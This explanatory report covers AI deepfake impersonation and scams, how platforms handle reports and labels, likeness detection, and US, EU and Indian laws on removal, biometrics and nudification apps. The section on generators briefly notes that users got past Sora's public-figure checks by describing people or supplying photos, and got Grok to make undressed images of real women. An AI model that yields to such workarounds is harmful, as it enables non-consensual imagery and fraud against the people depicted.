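In July 2025, Sharon Brightwell, a Florida woman with no public profile, answered a call from someone who sounded like her daughter, crying after a car accident. A man posing as a lawyer then asked for bail money, and she handed over $15,000 in cash, according to the Tampa television station WFLA.

VSquare, an investigative news outlet in Central Europe, uses her case to explain how such calls usually work. A clone of a relative's voice delivers a short, emotional plea, and someone posing as a lawyer or police officer then takes over, so the scammers don't need the clone to hold a conversation.

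Likeness detection could not have helped, because nobody uploaded anything. Calls like this are also hard to count as AI fraud, because without a recording nobody can test whether the voice was synthetic or a sobbing stranger's.

### What happens when outsiders report a fake

Ordinary reports from Jonathan Shaw's institute failed for days, but an intellectual property complaint succeeded within hours. A 2024 field experiment on X suggests that the type of complaint matters. Researchers led by Li Qiwei at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-made nude images, then reported 25 as copyright violations and 25 under X's rule against non-consensual nudity. X removed every image reported for copyright within about a day, but none of the others during the three weeks the researchers watched.

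The images were of the same kind, so the difference almost certainly came from how they were reported. In 2024, X risked having to pay damages if it ignored a valid copyright notice, but it faced no comparable risk if it failed to enforce its own nudity rule. The experiment covered one platform and 50 images, and it predates the US law that gives platforms 48 hours to remove such material. It therefore doesn't show how platforms respond now, but repeating it would cost little.

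Evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes mostly from journalists who reported fakes they were already writing about. Full Fact did this on several platforms while investigating supplement sellers, and got a different response from each:

- **TikTok** permanently banned the account that had impersonated David Taylor-Robinson, and blamed a moderating error for its earlier decision to leave the videos up.
- **YouTube** added "altered or synthetic content" labels to videos that appeared to show two American health experts.
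- **Meta** replied that it removes harmful misinformation, but Full Fact could see no action against the accounts it had reported.
- **X** had not replied by the time Full Fact published.

YouTube's response is the most puzzling, because a label leaves a doctor's face in a sales pitch the doctor never agreed to make. Maldita.es had a better result two months later when it reported one of the Mearsheimer channels, which YouTube soon removed for impersonation.

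In August 2026, NPR asked Meta about fake monologues by late-night television hosts. Meta asked for an example before it would answer, and took the page down after receiving one, according to WNYC's *Are you sure that Kimmel clip was real?* Sholas and Taylor-Robinson likewise got an account banned only after a journalist intervened.

These cases can't establish whether platforms act for the press and ignore everyone else, because reporters pick clear examples and a victim who gets a quick removal has no reason to call a reporter. A fair test would be to submit the same fakes through an ordinary user's account and a press office, then compare the results, much as Qiwei and colleagues compared two forms.

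Internal Meta documents suggest that ordinary users' reports rarely succeeded. According to a November 2025 Reuters report, Meta's safety staff estimated in 2023 that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging people, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of those reports. The estimate covers messages, not advertisements, and predates Meta's use of face matching against celebrity scams. But the staff who made it could see all the reports, which no outside auditor can.

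### Tests of AI labels

Labels are easier to audit than complaints, because a tester can upload a file of known origin and see whether a label appears. In the largest such test, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published 516 AI-made posts in autumn 2025 on platforms including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. Only about 30% received a correct label. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded one video made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to eight platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people look.

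The Post's video carried metadata recording how it was made, so this was an easy case. Scammers can remove such metadata or use software that never adds it. Both tests are more than a year old, and platforms may have improved since then, but fakes found in 2026 give little sign of it:

- Only six of the 15 Spanish Mearsheimer channels labelled any of their videos as synthetic, and those six did not label all of them.
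- A fake Jon Stewart monologue about the Italian prime minister had been on TikTok for more than two months when NPR found it, with no visible AI label.
- A 12-minute song in a cloned Eminem voice passed 100,000 views on YouTube within about a week. Tangermann (2026), in *Someone AI-Generated a Completely Fake Eminem Song*, found no AI label on it, only a line in the description calling it "fan-made". Listeners congratulated Eminem in the comments.

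Journalists found these videos because they had escaped notice, so the videos can't be used to calculate a labelling rate. But they show that popular videos can go unchecked. The Eminem song appeared prominently in a YouTube search for his name, above some of his real hits.

### Where people lose money

Official fraud statistics can give only a rough idea of how much harm takes place on public video, because most of them count by type of scam or method of contact. People reported $12.5 billion in fraud losses to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for 2024, including about $2.95 billion lost to imposters. The imposter category consists largely of people who claim to work for a bank, a company or a government agency, most of whom don't need to imitate anyone's face or voice. It does not separate AI-made impersonation from ordinary lies told by phone.

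The FTC's figures on how scammers first contacted people are more useful here. Scams that began on social media cost people $1.9 billion, more than any other method of contact and about 15% of all reported losses. Phone scams had the highest median loss, at $1,500.

Even 15% overstates what scanning uploads could reach, because it includes private messages, romance scams, fake shops and plenty of other fraud that doesn't imitate a real person. But it omits online advertisements and pop-ups, which the FTC counts separately, and some of those use fake endorsements. Replacing the illustrative 50% for harm on scanned platforms with 15% in the earlier five-factor calculation reduces the share of harm prevented from about 4% to 1.3%. This result applies only to fraud. For fake sexual images or invented political speeches, the share on public platforms could be much higher, and loss figures would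 not capture it.

In October 2025, a YouTube stream showed an AI-generated likeness of Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, promoting a cryptocurrency scheme during Nvidia's real keynote. Nearly 100,000 people were watching at one point, according to the trade publication CRN. YouTube describes likeness detection as a one-time search of newly uploaded videos, so it is unclear whether the tool checks a stream while it is live. A match found afterwards would come too late for anyone who had already sent money.

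Survey respondents often can't tell whether they have encountered AI fraud. In a Czech survey by the polling company Ipsos, about a quarter of people said they had personally encountered it, but only a third could explain what a deepfake was, according to Novinky's *Jen třetina Čechů ví, co je deepfake*. Some of that quarter may have met ordinary fraud and blamed AI, while other respondents may have been fooled by a fake without knowing it. The mobile operator Vodafone, which commissioned the survey as it prepared to offer customers a protective app, also had an interest in a worrying result.

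Impersonated doctors are probably undercounted too. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, said in Axios' *Doctors' growing AI deepfakes problem* (2026) that everyone in the profession knows someone whose identity has been misused, and that embarrassment keeps many of them quiet. None of these accounts cites a count from a medical body.

### Which fakes a face scan could have found

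Through most of 2026, YouTube's tool looked for enrolled people's faces in new uploads. The table applies that test to the cases above and to two others. One is from the consumer group Which?, whose *Deepfake doctors used to peddle weight-loss patches* describes YouTube advertisements with what looked like AI-made medical staff standing in front of a London hospital's logo. The other is a fake Jimmy Kimmel monologue that NPR found on YouTube, where it had been up for three weeks and had more than 230,000 views. Such clips typically show Kimmel for about ten seconds, then play his cloned voice over news footage.

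| Case | What the fake used | Could a scan of new uploads find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Grygar | An uneven, younger-looking face and a good voice clone | Probably, if he had enrolled |
| Mearsheimer | His face in the same setting, in several languages | Yes, but he could not yet enrol |
| Sholas | His face, altered after he complained | The first version probably, later ones less reliably, and only on platforms that scan |
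| Kimmel | His face for about ten seconds, then only his voice | Probably, if he had enrolled and the tool checked the opening |
| Eminem | A cloned singing voice | No, because the tool searched only for faces |
| Weight-loss patches | Invented staff and a real hospital's logo | No |
| Brightwell | A relative's voice in a phone call | No |

A face scan could therefore have found fakes in four of the seven cases, but none of these accounts shows that it did. Mearsheimer and Sholas could not use the tool because it did not exist or was closed to them, and Grygar's son learned of the channel through a stranger's link. NPR did not report whether Kimmel had enrolled. If he had, either the tool missed the clip, nobody requested its removal after the tool found it, or YouTube let it stay, perhaps as satire.

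Four out of seven is not a reliable estimate of the tool's coverage, because journalists find public videos much more easily than private calls. A collection of news stories will therefore heavily overrepresent the fakes that a scan can reach.

Sellers can also appear authoritative without copying a real person's face. Science Feedback found French-language YouTube channels that posed as doctors, sometimes under the names of real ones. A channel that uses a real doctor's name with an invented face would pass a face scan, but the doctor's patients might still believe it. Full Fact found many of the fakes it identified by searching for links to the supplement shop they advertised. That search worked on every platform, regardless of whose face the seller had used.

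The fakes are also easy to produce from old material. EBU Spotlight's *‘Deepfake epidemic’* describes an advertisement that linked to TikTok's own shop and made Karan Rajan, a doctor with a large online following, appear to recommend moringa capsules. The advertisement used a podcast interview from early 2023 in which he was talking about endometriosis. Rajan noticed the fake and posted a video exposing it, a remedy available mainly to people who already have an audience.

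### How most matches can be harmless

Axios reported in March 2026 that, according to YouTube, creators had flagged few matches for removal because most were fairly benign. These accounts and YouTube's statement can both be true, because the statement covered mainly established creators and invited testers. Mearsheimer's office was filing hundreds of removal requests during some of the same months, but it used YouTube's ordinary forms, so a count of requests made through likeness detection would presumably have included none of them.

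Mikhail Varshavski, a physician who makes videos as Doctor Mike and has more than 14 million subscribers, was one of the early users of likeness detection. He uses it to review dozens of AI-manipulated videos a week, according to a CNBC report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI. If he got 30 matches a week and one was a fake advertisement for a dangerous supplement, about 97% of his matches would be harmless, but he would still have to deal with 52 fake advertisements a year.

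A share of matches also does not reflect how many people saw each video, so a fan's joke with 200 views counts as much as a false lecture with 365,000. Varshavski's case suggests that the tool currently helps well-known, established creators most. He is famous enough that strangers imitate him every day, he has a financial reason to check the queue, and he had been on YouTube for nearly a decade before the tool arrived. Sholas, who found his double through a friend, had none of those advantages.

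## What laws require platforms to do and forbid them to do

The 2024 experiment on X suggests that platforms take a complaint more seriously when ignoring it could cost them money. Since then, lawmakers have passed or proposed laws that impose similar duties for faces, voices and intimate images. These laws differ in who can demand a removal, how quickly the platform must act, and what an uploader can do if a lawful video is removed. Other laws restrict face scanning, which likeness detection depends on.

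### Copyright notices and Section 230

Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a website that hosts other people's uploads can avoid paying damages for their infringement if it removes material promptly after a valid notice and closes the accounts of repeat infringers. It does not have to search for infringement. The law also lets an uploader file a counter notification, which normally gets the material restored unless the complainant sues.

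This system is fast because the platform doesn't have to decide who is right. But it protects copyrighted works, so it helps a victim of impersonation only if the fake copies one the victim owns.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. It usually protects the site even if it does nothing after someone complains about the use of their face. The law makes an exception for intellectual property, but courts disagree about whether that exception covers state rights such as the right of publicity.

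In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), an adult magazine sued companies that provided hosting and payment services to websites it accused of using stolen photographs of its models. The federal appeals court for California and other western states held that Section 230's exception for intellectual property covers only federal intellectual property law. It reasoned that a website's protection would otherwise depend on the differing laws of every state. Section 230 therefore blocked the magazine's right-of-publicity claims.

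The federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania disagreed in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). A security camera in a New York shop had photographed Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia newsreader, without her knowledge, and the picture later appeared in a dating advertisement on Facebook. The judges held, by two votes to one, that state publicity law could count as intellectual property law, so Section 230 did not block her claim. But Pennsylvania's statute protects only likenesses with commercial value. A newsreader can probably show that her likeness has some, but someone who is not well known might fail to, even in that court.

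Section 230 also doesn't protect a website from claims over content it helped create. Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, sued Meta over scam advertisements that used his likeness. In 2024 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, because Meta's advertising software might have helped shape the advertisements. The judge did not decide whether Meta was liable.

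### The NO FAKES bill

The NO FAKES bill would remove much of this uncertainty by creating a federal right. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* counts the version introduced in May 2026 as the fourth in about three years. The Senate Judiciary Committee then rewrote parts of it, and the details below come from the committee's text in the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026).

Everyone, famous or not, would have the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or appearance. A digital replica is a newly created, highly realistic computer-generated version of someone who did not give the performance, or whose performance was fundamentally altered. People could not sell the right during their lifetime, but they could license it for up to ten years in a signed agreement that describes the intended uses. Replicas made under a licence could still be used within its original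 terms after it expires, which weakens the ten-year limit.

Under the bill, a video platform would become liable only after receiving a valid notice or a court order, or deliberately avoiding one. It would then have to remove the replica "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible", but the bill sets no fixed number of hours. The bill would also count as intellectual property law under Section 230, so platforms could not use that section to block the new federal claim in any state.

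The bill exempts news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody, unless the replica shows sexually explicit conduct. Labelling a replica as AI-generated would not be a defence. The committee added protection for a purely coincidental resemblance to someone who isn't publicly known or whose likeness has no commercial value. This would help a game studio whose invented character happened to look like a real accountant.

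A platform that tried in good faith to follow the rules but was still liable would owe at least $25,000 per work. One that made no such effort would owe $5,000 for each display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work. It would reach that maximum after 150 displays, so even a video with few views could be expensive. Victims could instead claim their actual losses plus the profits from the replica, if these came to more.

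### Copies and new fakes

The bill also contains a staydown duty, which US copyright law lacks. After processing a notice, a video platform would have to remove later uploads that match the reported file's "digital fingerprint". The bill defines this as an identifier so specific that it is "effectively certain" not to match different material. One example is a cryptographic hash, a code that is calculated from a file and changes completely if someone alters a single pixel. A platform could choose a more tolerant method, perhaps one that recognises compressed copies as Content ID does, if it met this standard.

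Suppose Maurice Sholas, the New Orleans doctor, reports a fake vitamin advertisement, and the platform removes it and blocks new uploads of the same file. If the sellers then alter his face, as they did before, the new video will have a different fingerprint, and Sholas would have to find it and send another notice. John Mearsheimer's office would face the same problem with hundreds of separately generated lectures. Exact copies would also need their own notices if they were uploaded before the platform processed the first notice.

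A likeness template could find the altered video, but the bill does not require platforms to use one. They would have to remove reported replicas and later copies, with no duty to look for other fakes. Under the bill, voluntarily using a removal tool does not "alone confer actual knowledge" of a violation. A platform could therefore run likeness detection without becoming liable for every fake the tool found, but it would have little reason to act on a match until somebody complained.

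EFF's *Tell Congress* (2026) warns that the bill would in effect force platforms to filter "anything that might be a digital replica". The legal duty in the committee's text is narrower, because its fingerprint covers only copies of a particular file. The warning is more plausible if it means that platforms, to avoid lawsuits, might filter more than the law requires.

Even copy matching can remove lawful speech. If a doctor posts a video that plays part of a fake and explains why it is false, a matcher that accepts inexact matches might recognise the clip and block the warning. A strict hash would not block the doctor's video, but a scammer could evade it by trimming a second from the fake.

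### Notices and counter-notices

The person depicted could send an electronically signed notice that identified the replica and stated a good-faith belief that it was unauthorised and not exempt. A representative would also have to swear, under penalty of perjury, that they had authority to act. Record companies with exclusive contracts could send notices about fakes of their artists.

An uploader would have to do much more to object. The uploader's counter-notice would need an address, a telephone number, an explanation under penalty of perjury and a handwritten signature witnessed in person by a notary (an official who checks identities). If the platform decided to restore the video, it would have to send the complainant a copy of the full counter-notice. An anonymous satirist might reasonably refuse to file one, given the swatting that Cxlvxn reported during his copyright dispute. A complainant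 could also ask a court clerk for a subpoena to identify the uploader, without first proving a violation to a judge.

Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, writes that the platform restores the content if nobody sues within 14 days. The bill's wording is weaker, because it sets out what happens if a platform "opts" to restore the video. The platform could therefore leave the video offline even after receiving a fully compliant counter-notice.

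The bill would punish false notices more heavily than copyright law does. Anyone who knowingly misrepresented an important fact would owe at least $25,000 per notice, and failing to consider in good faith whether an exemption applied would count as a knowing misrepresentation. Christopher Brady agreed to pay $25,000 for his whole extortion scheme, so he would have risked much more under this rule. But the victim would still have to identify the person behind the notice and sue. The same penalty would apply to false counter-notices, which could discourage honest uploaders from filing one if they aren't sure what counts as satire.

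### Support, opposition and the Senate

The bill's sponsors argue that state laws and voluntary platform rules leave most people without a dependable remedy. In Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), Senator Chris Coons said that neither Tom Hanks nor an eighth-grader should have to worry about someone stealing their voice. The announcement describes how police arrested a Baltimore school athletic director over a fake recording of the principal appearing to make racist remarks. A right designed for celebrities would probably not have helped the principal much, because a principal's voice has little market value.

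Supporters include actors, record companies and the American Medical Association, as well as YouTube, TikTok and OpenAI. YouTube and TikTok support the law even though it could make them pay damages. But both already have systems for matching uploads, while a smaller competitor might have to build or buy one.

The main objection to the bill is that platforms would remove lawful videos to be safe. EFF signed a letter with the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups warning that a platform that wrongly judged a video to be satire could owe up to $750,000. That maximum applies to platforms that make no good-faith effort, and a court might apply the $25,000 minimum to one that generally followed the rules. Under the bill, a platform would also owe only actual damages if it reasonably believed that a video was not a digital replica. But this protection does not cover a reasonable belief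 that a replica was satire, which is harder to judge.

Even at the lower figure of $25,000, platforms still have a strong incentive to remove videos. If a platform is 90% sure that a video is lawful satire, and every mistake leads to a successful lawsuit, leaving the video up has an expected cost of $2,500 (10% × $25,000). Few videos earn that much, and removing one costs the platform almost nothing.

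Critics also worry about people licensing their faces without realising it. Meredith Rose of Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, told S&P Global that a company could buy a photo-editing app to acquire its users' likeness rights, and that people could lose those rights in bankruptcy. The committee's text now prohibits involuntary transfers, which deals with the bankruptcy problem, but it does not rule out an exclusive ten-year licence that somebody signs without reading carefully.

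The committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June, although several senators said it still needed work on free speech, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). On 30 September Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Ted Cruz objected, asking whether the bill might cover AI images that President Trump shares or satire from The Onion, as Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) recounts. His objection did not defeat the bill, but the sponsors will have to introduce it again if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

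### The 48-hour rule for intimate images

Congress has already passed a narrower law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which covers intimate images published without consent, including realistic AI-made ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' posts have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. According to FTC advice reprinted in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026), they must also remove copies within that time. The act itself requires platforms to make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies, so a newly generated image of the same person needs a new request.

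A signed request needs to identify the image, state that the person shown did not consent to its publication, and give contact details. The victim does not have to prove ownership of a photograph, have a valuable identity or enrol in a biometric system. This makes the law much more useful than likeness detection to schoolchildren, who cannot enrol in YouTube's tool.

The act has no counter-notice procedure and no specific penalty for false requests, and it protects platforms that remove a lawful image in good faith. The harm is limited because the act covers only intimate images, and few people have a good reason to publish a fake nude of someone who objects. But a rival or former partner could use a false request to get an adult performer's consensual video removed.

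Victims cannot use the act to sue a platform for missing the deadline, so enforcement depends on the FTC. By 20 May, the day after the duty took effect, the agency had sent warning letters, which do not impose fines, to a dozen websites. In September, the FTC asked people, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), to report platforms that had not responded after 48 hours.

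### The European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act covers every kind of illegal content, but other EU and national laws define what is illegal. Anyone can report a video. If the report makes the illegality clear without detailed legal analysis, the platform must act promptly or risk liability, though there is no general deadline in hours.

The act gives uploaders more protection than the American laws do. A platform has to explain why it removed something and offer a free appeal that software alone can't decide. The uploader can then go to an independent dispute body, though its decision isn't binding. Platforms also have to suspend people who frequently file clearly unfounded notices. The largest platforms have to assess and reduce wider risks, and the act lists marking deepfakes as one possible measure. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

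EU law forbids governments to make platforms monitor everything their users post, but courts can order platforms to block specific content if it reappears. Eckart von Hirschhausen, a German doctor and television presenter, went to court over deepfake advertisements for weight-loss products on Facebook. In March 2025 an appeals court in Frankfurt held that once Meta knew about one of them, it had to look for equivalent versions without waiting for another complaint. The court's examples included the same video with a different crop, colour filter or caption. This duty covers more than identical files, but it might not cover a deepfake of him reading a new script.

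Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required people and companies that use AI to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. The duty is lighter for obvious satire and art, and purely personal, non-professional use is exempt. The duty applies to whoever makes the deepfake, not to the platform that hosts it, and a scammer who is already breaking fraud law is unlikely to label it.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, went much further in its *Russmedia* ruling of December 2025. On a Romanian marketplace, someone had posted an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The marketplace's operator removed it less than an hour after she complained, but other websites had already copied it.

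The court held that the marketplace was responsible under data protection law for personal data in its users' advertisements. Before publishing an advertisement, the marketplace had to identify any sensitive information, such as claims about someone's sex life, and check whether the advertiser was the person concerned. If the advertiser was someone else, the marketplace had to refuse the advertisement unless the advertiser could show explicit consent or another legal justification. It also had to take measures against copying. The EU's usual protection for hosting companies did not exempt it from these duties.

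If other courts apply *Russmedia* to social media, platforms might have to check many uploads before anyone sees them. It is unclear whether courts will do so, because the case concerned a marketplace with its own commercial interest in the advertisements, and the duty to check in advance applied to sensitive data. That duty easily covers a fake sexual advertisement, but not a video in which Jonathan Shaw appears to criticise metformin, because the video reveals nothing about his own health.

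### India

India has set much shorter deadlines. Under rules that took effect in February 2026, a platform has two hours, down from 24, to act when the person shown or someone acting for them complains about nudity or electronic impersonation. It has three hours, down from 36, to act on removal orders from courts and government authorities.

Platforms with more than five million registered users in India also have to ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label synthetic content. A platform that breaks the rules can lose its legal protection for what users post. These checks rely on deepfake detectors, which often fail on videos made by new generators, so a platform could follow the rules and still label the wrong videos.

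India's two-hour deadline could make a real difference to a fraud victim, since removal within hours prevented most views in the simulation by Truong and colleagues. But the simulation measured time from publication, while India's deadline starts with the complaint. Two hours also leaves little time to find a reviewer who speaks the right language and can recognise a joke about a local politician.

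The table sets out the main differences.

| Law | What it covers | Who can trigger removal | Deadline | What the uploader can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright law | Copied works | The copyright owner or an agent | Prompt | File a counter-notice, which normally restores the material |
| NO FAKES bill | Unauthorised digital replicas | The person depicted, a licensee, an agent or some record companies | As soon as feasible | File a notarised counter-notice, which the platform may reject |
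| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Intimate images published without consent | The person depicted or a representative | 48 hours | The act provides no procedure |
| EU Digital Services Act | Illegal content | Anyone | Prompt, with no general number of hours | Appeal to the platform, then to an outside body |
| India's 2026 rules | Nudity and impersonation, in the case of the two-hour limit | The person depicted or a representative | Two hours | Complain and appeal after removal |

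### What is known about the effects

Little direct evidence shows how these laws affect impersonation. The X experiment tested copyright notices, but it also provides a baseline for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, because X left up every image reported as non-consensual nudity. If researchers repeated the test and X now removed such images within 48 hours, the new law would be the most likely explanation.

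Complaints to the FTC cannot provide the same evidence because they don't show how many requests platforms received. A hundred reports of missed deadlines would be alarming if platforms had received 200 requests, but much less so if they had received 200,000. Complaints might also rise because more victims had heard of the reporting site, even if platforms were getting faster.

Truong and colleagues calculated long delays in removal under the Digital Services Act in Europe for 2024, but their figures don't show whether removal would have been slower without the Act.

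Experience with another American law gives some support to the fear of excessive removal. In 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, which reduced Section 230's protection for websites that facilitate prostitution or sex trafficking. Before any court had applied the law to it, Craigslist responded to the threat of liability by closing its entire personal advertisements section in the United States, including advertisements from people looking for friends or dates. A 2021 government audit found that prosecutors had used the law's new criminal offence only once.

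NO FAKES carries a smaller risk that a platform would close a whole service, because the platform could usually avoid damages by removing individual videos. But it would have a reason to accept doubtful complaints, and nobody would see most of the resulting mistakes unless platforms published how many notices they received and how often uploaders objected.

### Laws that restrict face scanning

Removal laws push platforms to find fakes sooner, but biometric privacy laws restrict how they can search for them. If someone in Chicago uploads a wedding video with 80 guests, the software has to scan every face to check whether any guest is an enrolled actor. The guests never agreed to the scan, and most will never know it happened.

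Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to give written notice and get a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry or a voiceprint. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. If a court applied the law to a million people in scanned videos, negligent violations alone could cost a platform $1 billion. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case under the law over software that suggested names for faces in photographs.

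A later case, *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), gives YouTube a good argument. Clayton Zellmer did not use Facebook, but his friends uploaded pictures of him, and Facebook's software compared his face with its users' faces. A federal appeals court ruled for Meta because the numbers it briefly created from a non-user's face could not identify him. YouTube similarly says that the scans it discards cannot identify anyone who has not enrolled. The Illinois Supreme Court could still interpret its state's law differently. The argument is also weaker for a false match, because the software then keeps a stranger's video linked to someone else's name.

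Likeness detection is harder to justify under European law. YouTube says it relies on consent to process enrolled people's data and on "legitimate interests" for everyone else, including children. Legitimate interests is a general legal basis that lets a company use personal data if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. But the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a further justification for using biometric data to identify someone, such as explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, and legitimate interests does not qualify.

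YouTube's position therefore depends on whether scanning an unenrolled guest counts as using biometric data to identify her. YouTube says this isn't facial recognition because the tool can recognise only people who have signed up. The opposing argument is that the software has to measure her face and compare it with enrolled users' templates to determine that she isn't one of them.

European data protection regulators' guidance on video surveillance discusses a very similar example, in which a hotel scans its guests' faces to recognise VIPs who have agreed to it. The regulators conclude that the hotel also needs the consent of all the other guests. In a 2019 case about police cameras in South Wales, British judges held that scanning passers-by involved sensitive biometric processing even when the system found no match and deleted the data at once. Neither example is exactly like YouTube,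 but both make YouTube's reliance on legitimate interests look vulnerable.

YouTube lets enrolled people decide separately whether it may use their face and voice templates to improve its detection models, and they can withdraw that permission later. This doesn't help the wedding guests, who have no account setting to exclude their faces from the scan.

A platform can reduce the problem by scanning fewer videos. Meta's system, for example, scans suspected scam advertisements, not wedding videos. Even so, Meta left out the EU, Britain, South Korea, Texas and Illinois when it began tests in late 2024 because it lacked regulatory clearance there, Reuters reported. Meta extended the system to Britain and the EU in March 2025, after talks with regulators, and asked public figures there to opt in.

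## Controls at the generator, the advertiser and the payment

Biometric law makes it risky for a platform to scan every upload for faces, and a scan cannot detect a fake phone call. Companies can also stop impersonation at other points. An AI company can refuse to make the fake, a platform can refuse to sell the advertisement, and a bank can hold the payment.

### Consent and refusal in AI generators

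OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos, in September 2025. Users could scan their own faces and let other people put them in videos (iAfrica). OpenAI called this feature "cameos", then renamed it "characters" after the company Cameo won a legal challenge. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), people decided who could use their character and could withdraw permission at any time. They could also see and delete any video that included it, including other users' unpublished drafts.

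In this design, the company records the person's consent before the video exists. This removes the need to produce a contract in a later dispute, which likeness detection cannot do.

OpenAI also said it took measures to block depictions of public figures who had not set up a character. Within three weeks, users had still made deepfakes of the actor Bryan Cranston. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reports that OpenAI then issued a joint statement with Cranston, the actors' union and several talent agencies about protecting voices and likenesses. Users also made videos of dead celebrities such as Martin Luther King Jr. doing outlandish things. OpenAI restricted these only after an outcry from families and the union, according to NPR's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026).

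A generator can check a request for a famous name, or check the finished video for a famous face. Both checks need a list of people to protect, and an unknown dentist is unlikely to be on it. Users can sometimes get round a name check by describing the person or supplying a photograph. OpenAI later allowed photographs of real people if the user declared that the people shown had consented, though *Creating with Sora safely* says the company put stricter limits on videos made from them. A scammer can make a false declaration, as Christopher Brady did on YouTube's copyright form.

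OpenAI closed the app in April 2026. It wanted to move resources to more profitable work, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. The closure is therefore not evidence that the consent system had failed. It's also impossible to tell from the known failures how many fakes the system prevented.

YouTube introduced a narrower system in May 2026. Creators can record their own face and voice to make an avatar for short videos, and YouTube automatically marks the results as AI-made, according to PPC Land. This gives honest users a safe way to make AI videos of themselves. But an impersonator can make a fake with other software and upload it to YouTube.

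A generator's refusals also depend on what its company is willing to block. Around the turn of 2026, users got Grok, the chatbot built into X, to edit photographs of real women to make the women appear partly or fully undressed. The same company controlled the generator and the platform, so it could have refused these requests before any image existed.

### The ban on nudification apps

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The Grok scandal helped persuade the European Parliament to insist on the ban, according to The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act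 Ban Takes Effect Today*.

The ban applies most clearly to apps designed to undress people in photographs. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that it also covers a general-purpose system if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken "reasonable and adequate safety measures". *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) mentions safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of such measures. A company could have a defence if a determined user got past a serious safeguard, but probably not if the tool produced such images on request.

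The ban applies even if the victim has not found the image, identified who posted it or filed a complaint. It also carries little risk to lawful speech, because it covers only intimate material made without consent. But it does not cover other kinds of impersonation, such as a fake doctor selling supplements.

Digital rights groups have criticised how lawmakers wrote the prohibition. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) calls it rushed and argues that the AI Act already had a proper process for adding prohibitions. Before lawmakers agreed the final text, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) warned that a ban could make open-source developers liable when others removed their safeguards. The exemption for reasonable safety measures partly addresses this concern, though courts have yet to decide what is reasonable for software that anyone can modify.

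The ban is too new for there to be evidence of its effects. One way to measure them would be to count advertisements for nudification apps. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, found that many came from repeat offenders who were easy to detect. If a similar count in Europe fell sharply in 2027, the apps would at least have become harder to find on Meta's platforms, although their makers might have moved to other sites.

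### Models that anyone can download

A company that runs a generator on its own computers can inspect each request. It loses that control once it publishes the model for download, because people can then run it on their own computers and remove its filters.

They can also train it to depict one person. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. If *W* is one of the model's large tables of numbers, LoRA adds the product of two much thinner tables, *B* and *A*:

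adapted table = *W* + *BA*

For example, a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns contains 16 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, the add-on contains only 128,000, or 0.8% as many, so it is quick to train and easy to share.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Some models needed as few as 20 pictures of the target, about 15 minutes of training and a powerful consumer graphics card. In a separate sample of popular models from Civitai and a similar site, Hugging Face, the researchers identified 2,083 deepfake models, 96% of which depicted women.

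The targets were not all famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers found no mention of the depicted person's consent in the descriptions they examined, and many tags and descriptions hinted at sexual use.

The study's data end in December 2024 and cover still images, not video. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate any pictures and instead judged the models by their names, tags and descriptions. Download counts don't show how many fakes people made or published. But the study shows that many people could make a fake without asking a company's permission.

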